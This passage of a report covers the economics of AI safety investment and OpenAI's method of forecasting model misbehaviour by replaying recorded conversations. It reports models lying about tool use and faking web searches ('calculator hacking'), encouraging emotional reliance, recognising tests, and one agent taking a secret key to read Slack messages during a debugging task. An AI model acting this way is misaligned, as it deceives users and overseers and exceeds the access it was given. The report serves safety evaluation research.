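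The data on businesses that use AI is better. In a 2025 survey by McKinsey and Stanford HAI, 71% of organisations said they were actively reducing the risk of inaccurate answers, up from 55% a year earlier, and 61% said the same of cybersecurity risks. Only 22% were working on fairness, down from 29%, and 6% on environmental impact. Among companies with revenues of at least $30 billion, 41% planned to invest $25 million or more in responsible AI.

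These customers' priorities resemble those in the AI companies' papers, which also emphasised accuracy. They also fit what developers told Reuel and colleagues about running the tests that help sell a product. If developers respond to such customers, they will work hard to reduce wrong answers and much less to reduce bias.

### A model of safety investment

How much a company invests in safety also depends on who pays when something goes wrong. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

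The provider pays to run the model and collect safety data, and it charges each firm an access fee. Each firm also covers its production costs, any safety data it adds, and losses from accidents, such as fines or a damaged reputation. The provider doesn't bear those losses, but it can charge more for a safer model.

Tsoy assumes that accidents become less likely as safety data accumulate, so that a firm's cost for each unit it produces is

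*a* + *b* ÷ *N*^β,

where *N* is the amount of useful safety data. The first term, *a*, is the cost that would remain even with a perfectly trained model. The second is the cost of avoidable accidents, which starts at *b* and falls faster when β is larger. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves it.

The provider's data are less useful to a travel agency than examples from its own customers. Tsoy therefore discounts them:

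*N* = *k* + *n*^ρ,

where *k* is the number of examples the firm collects and *n* is the number from the provider, counting the model's initial safety as one example. The transfer parameter ρ is between 0 and 1. A higher value means that the provider's general data help more with the firm's task.

Suppose there are 20 firms and every example costs $1, whoever collects it. Each firm wants the equivalent of 5,000 useful examples, because any more would cost more than the accidents they prevent. The provider's data save each firm *n*^ρ dollars, and the provider recovers half of that through a subscription fee. It therefore earns 20 × 0.5 × *n*^ρ from its data and spends about *n*. Its profit is highest when *n* = (10ρ)^(1/(1 − ρ)). These numbers are invented, but the formulas are Tsoy's:

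| | High transfer (ρ = 0.8) | Low transfer (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's examples | 32,768 | 25 |
| Their value to each firm, in its own examples | 4,096 | 5 |
| Examples each firm adds | 904 | 4,995 |
| Total useful examples | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The travel agencies' chatbots end up equally safe in both cases. But when transfer is low, the agencies do nearly all the safety work, because the provider has little reason to collect data that would hardly help its customers.

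Tsoy's main result is that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The provider, however, may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. In the low-transfer example, it would collect 100 examples instead of 25 if it kept all the savings.

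Making the provider share the firms' existing liability would not change this, since the provider would pass the cost back to the firms in higher fees. A legal minimum for safety would never reduce investment, but a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market or lead the firms to stop using its model.

The analysis is purely theoretical. It assumes that the firms have similar costs, that AI does not let one of them drive out the others, and that extra safety data never make a product less useful. It also leaves out catastrophic risks, so it can't show whether developers invest enough in preventing their models from helping with biological weapons.

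### Uses that no firm pays for

Tsoy does not discuss uses without a paying firm, but one can infer from the formulas what would happen to them. Suppose people also ask the travel agencies' model for personal advice, and no company has built a product for this. The provider still collects 32,768 examples because they transfer well to the agencies' work. If they transfer poorly to personal advice, with a ρ of 0.5, they are worth only 181 examples there, and no firm adds the 4,819 that would bring the total to 5,000.

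With β at 0.5, 1.4% of the travel chatbots' original avoidable accident costs would remain, compared with 7.4% of the avoidable harm from personal advice. People asking for advice get some protection as a side effect of the agencies' demand, but nobody has a commercial reason to close the gap.

The outcome could be worse for a harm that needs its own kind of safety data. Tsoy extends the model to several such harms and finds that companies decide separately how much to invest in preventing each. If a harm costs the firms nothing, its *b* is zero, and by the same formulas neither the firms nor the provider would spend anything to prevent it, however badly it hurt users.

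ChatGPT doesn't fit Tsoy's model exactly, because OpenAI both provides the AI model and sells the product. A scandal or lawsuit over personal advice therefore harms OpenAI directly, even if the user paid nothing. In Tsoy's terms, the embarrassment over sycophancy in April 2025 raised *b*, which would give OpenAI a commercial reason to add its sycophancy tests.

Donations can also pay for safety work that the market neglects. In November 2026 OpenAI pledged $2 million for research on how AI affects children and how to protect them, and the researchers are free to publish negative findings (EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*, 2026). Coefficient's expected 2026 budget for catastrophic risks is 500 times the size of that pledge.

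## Testing a new model on recorded conversations

Someone usually has to choose what a safety test will cover. In June 2026 OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method in which people's past conversations with ChatGPT determine much of the coverage. The company gives an unreleased model conversations that people had with an older one and checks how the new model replies. If many people have started asking for personal advice, as they had before OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o, the test will include their requests even if nobody at the company planned for them.

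### How the simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation only up to the chosen message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have software search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
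4. Have a grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, count how often each known kind occurs. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

In an invented example, a woman discusses her divorce with the old model for several messages, then asks whether she should stop seeing her friends. The new model receives the conversation through that question and answers it. A grader checks whether the answer encourages her to depend on ChatGPT.

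OpenAI had done something similar when it tested InstructGPT on requests from customers whose prompts it had kept out of training. But labellers in that test mainly said which answers they preferred, whereas the simulation estimates how often particular things will go wrong, which the company can then check.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The forecasts came from about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, the model before GPT-5.4, and were checked against about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release.

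In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour. They measured accuracy with an error factor, the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller. If the actual rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both have an error factor of 1.5. The median error factor for all the forecasts was also 1.5, but a few errors were roughly ten times larger.

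These are five of the 20 results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

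The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The forecast for emotional reliance, which matters most for personal advice, was much less accurate. The simulation predicted a rate slightly below GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate was two and a half times as high as GPT-5.2's.

Most of the largest errors seem to come from flaws in OpenAI's copy of ChatGPT rather than changes in what people asked. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, where a perfect copy would have reproduced the actual rates. They estimate that the largest error factor would have been about 2.5 with a perfect copy. OpenAI can probably fix many of these flaws, for example by running the model through the same software that serves its customers.

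Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They published the April forecasts, which were blind but came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

### Comparison with simpler forecasts

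A developer could also assume that each rate will stay the same. The simulation was closer than this forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these behaviours, but can identify them only after the release.

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a test made up of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI uses this test for its system cards and launch decisions. The comparison covers changes in the rates of nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases, 27 changes in all. Thirteen of these were changes by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

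Three of the six mistakes by Challenging Prompts concern extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change each time, and Williams and colleagues counted that as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation is right on 9 out of 10 changes and Challenging Prompts on 7. Over all 27 changes, including the small ones, the simulation is right on 20 and Challenging Prompts on 16. The simulation is still more accurate, but its lead is smaller than in the headline figures.

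Extremism is still a fair example of what a fixed list of prompts can miss. In actual use, GPT-5.4 produced extremist content more than five times as often as GPT-5.2, though in fewer than 5 of every 100,000 replies.

### The misbehaviour nobody was looking for

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI had no test for this because nobody had thought of it. Williams and colleagues later ran their automatic search on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour, so the method would have revealed it before the release.

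A chosen list of tasks can't provide this kind of discovery, but this is only one discovery, and the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI knows of no other new misbehaviour in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, so there was nothing else for the search to find or miss. The large error for GPT-5.4 in the table shows that discovering a behaviour is easier than predicting how common it will be in the next model.

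### A failure in one of ten million conversations

Random sampling works badly for rare failures. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a sample of *n* is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, the chances are:

| Conversations sampled | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 2% |
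| 1.3 million | 12% |
| 10 million | 63% |
| 30 million | 95% |

The 12% applies to all the study's conversations combined. With the 200,000 conversations used for the GPT-5.4 forecasts, OpenAI would have had only a 2% chance of the failure appearing. If it did appear, the grader or the automatic search would still have to notice it.

At 2.5 billion messages a day and an assumed ten messages per conversation, ChatGPT would have 250 million conversations a day, and such a failure would occur in about 25 of them. That rate might be tolerable if the failure were a rude answer, but not if it were working instructions for a biological weapon.

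OpenAI accepts that the method, as tested, can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and calls the method "a complement to, not a replacement for" tests aimed at particular dangers. Experts who try to make a model misbehave don't have to wait for a dangerous request to turn up in a sample.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose that all the failures occur in the 1% of conversations that mention viruses, and that one in 100,000 of those conversations contains a failure. A sample of 1.3 million of them would then contain about 13 failures. Dividing the measured rate by 100 gives the rate for all conversations. But someone must first guess that the failures involve viruses, so this approach relies on some of the judgement that random sampling was meant to avoid.

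### Whose conversations the test includes

OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It also left out business accounts, products that other companies build on its models, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which people can choose when they don't want ChatGPT to keep a conversation. Some of these exclusions protect privacy, while OpenAI excluded files because of technical limits. People with something embarrassing or frightening to discuss may be especially likely to withhold their data, so the sample could understate the most sensitive uses.

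The study is also limited to OpenAI's Thinking models, which reason at length before they answer. In an August 2026 update to its GPT-5.6 documentation, OpenAI says it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because these account for the vast majority of use. The published error factors may therefore not apply to the quick answers that most people get.

The recorded conversations also leave out people who don't use ChatGPT yet and requests that nobody makes because the old model can't fulfil them. A criminal who found GPT-5.2 useless for hacking might come back when a stronger model appears. Changes in what people asked caused only modest errors for GPT-5.4, but that model was a fairly small step from the previous one. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

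### What one reply can't show

In the simulation, the new model writes a single reply to a conversation that the old model helped shape. Suppose the new model is slightly more flattering. Over 40 replies, it might persuade someone that their family is against them. The simulation would show only the 40th reply, following 39 from the old model, and that reply might look harmless.

Williams and colleagues tried simulating several replies in early experiments, but their estimates hardly improved. That result may hold for most of the 20 behaviours, which a model can show in one reply, for example by lying about a tool. It is less reassuring for emotional reliance. OpenAI tests for harms of this kind separately, using a simulated user that holds a long conversation with the model and reacts to its replies. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports results for mental health, emotional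 reliance and self-harm, and says that some problems may emerge only over long exchanges. But the test is deliberately difficult, so its failure rates don't show how often these harms occur in real use.

### What the graders look for

The test conversations come from actual use, but OpenAI still decides what counts as bad behaviour. Its 20 categories include hate, fabricated facts and unsafe help with self-harm. None covers ordinary bad advice, treating groups of people unequally without being hateful, or flattery. One grader looks for replies that reinforce delusions, so it might have flagged GPT-4o's answer about radio signals, but probably not its praise for a silly business plan. The automatic search for new misbehaviour might have flagged both.

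Comparing the forecast with the rate measured after release can't reveal what the grader misses, because the same grader produces both numbers. If it misses half of all harmful replies about eating disorders, both numbers will be half of what they should be, and the forecast can still look accurate. Some graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to tell a lie from a mistake, and this method will stop working if future models' reasoning reveals less.

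### Whether the model notices the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of conventional tests. Most of the conventional tests were identifiable by exam-style questions or other obvious signs. Real requests lack these signs, which gives testing on recorded conversations a considerable advantage.

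It is harder to build a test that a coding agent can't tell from real use, because an agent may use hundreds of tools in one task and OpenAI can't run an unreleased model on live systems to see whether it damages them. Another language model therefore simulates the tools' responses, using a copy of the original files and records of earlier responses. In a trial with OpenAI employees' coding tasks, a model was given pairs of recordings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

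The same approach was less convincing for GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of the roughly 54,000 Codex tasks mentioned earlier, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original recordings, which came from a mix of models. Astra did serious things that users would probably object to in 34 tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 73. In one task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra still did much better than Sol when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness of being tested, so this awareness probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

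### From research to release decisions

OpenAI has begun to publish these forecasts when it releases a model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce forbidden sexual content in 0.07% of replies, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. The predicted rate of unacceptable replies about mental health is 0.02%, down from 0.03%. OpenAI judged that the increase in sexual content did not materially change the overall risk. A forecast can work as a launch-blocking test only if the company decides beforehand what rate is too high.

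OpenAI also published forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5, but the card does not complete the method's last step, which is to compare them with the actual rates. OpenAI had since changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison. It says it will prioritize such checks in future cards. Until it publishes them regularly, outsiders have to rely on the results for GPT-5.4 and earlier models.

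### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can't run the simulation on OpenAI's data because the conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat, a public collection of conversations, could substitute for that data. People contributed their conversations to WildChat between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

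The OpenAI researchers had newer models write the last reply in about 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Using WildChat, the researchers also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in the WildChat test at about the actual rate, although the conversations took place more than a year before that model existed.

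WildChat is a poor substitute for conversations in which a model uses tools or works through a long task. For the six behaviours most relevant to such work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. The contributors also knew their conversations would become public, so WildChat may contain few of the painful personal questions people ask in private.

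Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke severe misbehaviour. Both methods rated the same model as better in 53 of 55 pairs. Testing on WildChat prompts might therefore reveal something about severe risks, but Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall scores partly reflect common faults such as inventing facts. They acknowledge that the judge may favour OpenAI's models.

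Only the other companies have the conversations needed to check how well WildChat predicts their models' actual failure rates. Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to test public collections against their private records. They also want newer collections that include tool use, which would also help the makers of downloadable models such as Apertus, who have no conversations of their own to replay.
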